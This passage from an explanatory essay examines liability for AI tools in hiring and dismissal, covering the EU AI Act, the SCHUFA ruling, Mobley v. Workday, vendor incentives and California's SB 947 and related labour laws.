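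The delay matters more to workers because, until December 2027, the employer in the example could use its scheduler to select people for dismissal without breaching any of the high-risk duties. The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to sell early. The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has already applied since February 2025.

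### When a supplier's score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Employers can easily claim that a manager made the decision, but the EU Court of Justice weakened that defence in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023.

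A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA would explain only the outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA wouldn't have owed one and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

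The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sells employers a reliability score for each worker. If managers dismiss nearly everyone with a low score, the score may count as the decision even though a manager signs each dismissal. This approach would weaken UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict, that a physician makes every denial, because a court would ask how heavily the physician relied on the prediction.

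But SCHUFA calculated its scores on its own account, whereas a workplace vendor often processes staff data on the employer's instructions, which makes the employer mainly responsible under data protection law. The court also didn't specify how much reliance is too much. An employer that follows 95 per cent of the scores probably relies on them too much, but one that follows about half may not, even if its managers are bad at spotting wrong scores. Article 22 also has exceptions, including for explicit consent, although people then keep a right to human intervention.

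### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering a similar question about who made a decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026).

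Mobley mainly claims disparate impact, meaning that a practice excludes one group more than others, whatever its author intended. The federal laws he relies on mostly bind employers, and Workday wasn't his employer, but those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be such an agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited people for employers.

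Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability, which was also the EU court's concern. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported the agent theory.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court has since approved a notice to potential members and ordered Workday to produce its customer list. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order that followed in March as "not much, carry on".

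Mobley then filed a third amended complaint. In early July, Fellows reported in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (2026) that Lin had largely denied Workday's request to dismiss parts of it. According to Duane Morris, that ruling was mostly procedural and concerned matters such as the plaintiffs' connection to California. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was its customers' agent.

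Even if Mobley wins, the agent theory may not help workers whose employer repurposes a tool. Workday's customers allegedly gave it the job of screening applicants, which is the service it sold them. The call centre in the earlier example gave its vendor the job of filling shifts, but then used the scheduler to choose people for dismissal, which the vendor had never agreed to do on its behalf. The dismissed workers could sue the call centre, but suing the vendor would be much harder.

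### Does liability make a vendor control use or disclaim it?

A vendor that could be liable for its customers' decisions can either monitor how they use its product or, at much lower cost, state in the manual that they must not use it to dismiss anyone.

A vendor's incentive to prevent misuse of its product depends heavily on how much weight courts and regulators give a disclaimer. In an invented example, a scheduling vendor has a 5 per cent chance each year of paying $4 million because customers used its product to select people for dismissal, an expected cost of $200,000. For $120,000 a year, it could check how customers use the product and block this misuse, which would cut the chance to 1 per cent. If disclaimers made no difference, the checks would save the vendor $160,000 a year, more than they cost. But if a disclaimer alone cut the chance to 2 per cent, the remaining expected cost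 would be only $80,000, so the checks would cost more than they could save.

In the EU, a vendor that clearly rules out high-risk use can avoid both the provider's duties and the duty to help an employer that ignores the restriction. But under the draft guidelines, excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or sales pitch promote it. A vendor would therefore have to stop its salespeople from showing customers how to rank their staff. This is a modest form of control, but the vendor exercises it before the sale, while it still has some influence over how the tool is used.

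After the sale, the Act requires an employer using a high-risk system to report serious incidents and certain risks to the vendor, which gives the vendor a little more information. But an employer that deliberately ignores the instructions seems unlikely to report itself. The vendor of a system that isn't high-risk doesn't get even these reports.

In the United States, a vendor's disclaimer can't bind job applicants, who never signed its contract with the employer. The vendor can instead require the employer to repay anything the vendor loses in court, and SGR Law expects disputes over such arrangements. This moves the cost to the employer, which controls the tool's use. Employers may become more careful as a result, but the vendor has less reason to care how the tool is used. The agent theory could affect product design more directly. If a vendor is liable for taking over the employer's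 decisions, it has a reason to sell software that organises applications and leaves rejections to people. But it might only rename its score an "insight" without changing how the software works.

It is too early to tell which of these responses will dominate, because vendors have had little time to react to Mobley's case and the EU's high-risk duties haven't begun.

### California's second attempt

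Ogletree Deakins notes that California had already finalised two sets of rules on automated employment decisions in 2025. Its civil rights regulations, in force since that October, define an employer's agent to include anyone who carries out functions such as screening or promotion on the employer's behalf, even through an automated system. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require many larger employers to notify people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions such as hiring and dismissal.

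Unions wanted a more direct restriction on automated dismissals. The "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He objected that employers would have had to notify workers about even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. In the invented call centre, the scheduler was innocuous until the employer found another use for it, which weakens this objection.

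Newsom signed a successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The law still bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on such a system, a person must review and corroborate its output. Workers have a right to know that the employer used such a system and to request the data behind the decision.

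Requiring corroboration is stricter than requiring approval, because the reviewer has to find evidence outside the system. According to a California Legislature analysis, a June version of the bill listed supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence, and barred employers from using an output they couldn't corroborate. But a supervisor who has watched an agent's reliability score fall all year may write "unreliable" in the evaluation, and the employer could then offer that evaluation as independent support for the score.

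Few states have comparable rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions and has forbidden uses that have a discriminatory effect. SB 947's author called the California law the first of its kind in the country. When Governor Newsom signed it, the president of the Massachusetts Labor Federation was still urging her state to act.

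### What human review costs and what the law leaves vague

Employers' lawyers object that human review defeats the point of automation. Crowell & Moring warns in *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* that it arguably limits any efficiency gained from such tools. The time required looks small for a call centre. If the centre considers disciplining or dismissing 30 people a year and each review takes three hours, a manager spends 90 hours on reviews, or a little over two working weeks. A delivery app that removes thousands of couriers would need far more review time, but those couriers also have the most to lose from an unchecked mistake.

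The EU's duties are a heavier burden on small companies. A call centre that becomes a provider must document and test the tool, and it may have nobody who can do that. This burden is useful if it deters an employer from using a scheduler to choose whom to dismiss, but less so if it also discourages a small firm from adapting a tool in a way its staff would welcome.

The EU's rules on oversight are also vague. Article 14 requires a provider to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own resources. Overseers must have "necessary support", which could include enough time, but neither article sets a minimum amount of time. An employer could train a manager, give them authority to reverse any ranking, and schedule one afternoon for 200 cases. Experiments on rubber-stamping suggest that the manager would approve many bad rankings.

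No fixed review time would suit both a swapped shift and a dismissal, so some vagueness is reasonable. Technical standards could set more specific tests, such as whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors. California's rule is narrower than the EU's, but under it an investigator can ask for something definite, the evidence that corroborated the output.

### Laws on whether a job may go

SB 947 and the EU's high-risk rules govern how an employer treats individual workers. An employer that closes a team because software can do its work may not need an AI system to assess anyone. A few of California's new laws address the replacement of workers, mostly in public education. The table follows the summaries by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or supported all of these laws.

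| Law | What it requires | What it leaves to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Human oversight and corroboration when AI is used to discipline or fire someone | How many jobs to keep |
| AB 1979 | Licensed health professionals, not AI, make clinical decisions | How many professionals to employ |
| SB 951 | More information for workers about layoffs caused by AI | Whether to make the layoffs |
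| SB 928 | No replacement of California State University faculty by AI | How faculty use AI |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people | How they use AI |
| AB 1609 | A human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request | Who or what answers everyone else |

Newsom vetoed two of the bills unions wanted, both meant to protect health-care workers from AI, as Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

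SB 928 and AB 2148 come closest to guaranteeing that people keep the work, but they don't guarantee how many people will keep it. A university that used AI to double its class sizes could employ fewer lecturers and might still argue that AI hadn't replaced any of them. Such laws are also easier to defend for teachers, whose presence is part of what the public pays for, than for work where customers may not mind who does it.

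AB 1609, the law most likely to affect a call centre's staffing, lets customers choose whether to speak to a person. In the earlier example, 100 agents each handle 300 contacts a month. If software could answer everyone and one customer in ten asked for a person, people would handle 3,000 contacts a month, enough work for ten agents. The employer would need a few more agents to keep waits under 15 minutes at busy times, but the law wouldn't require it to keep the rest.
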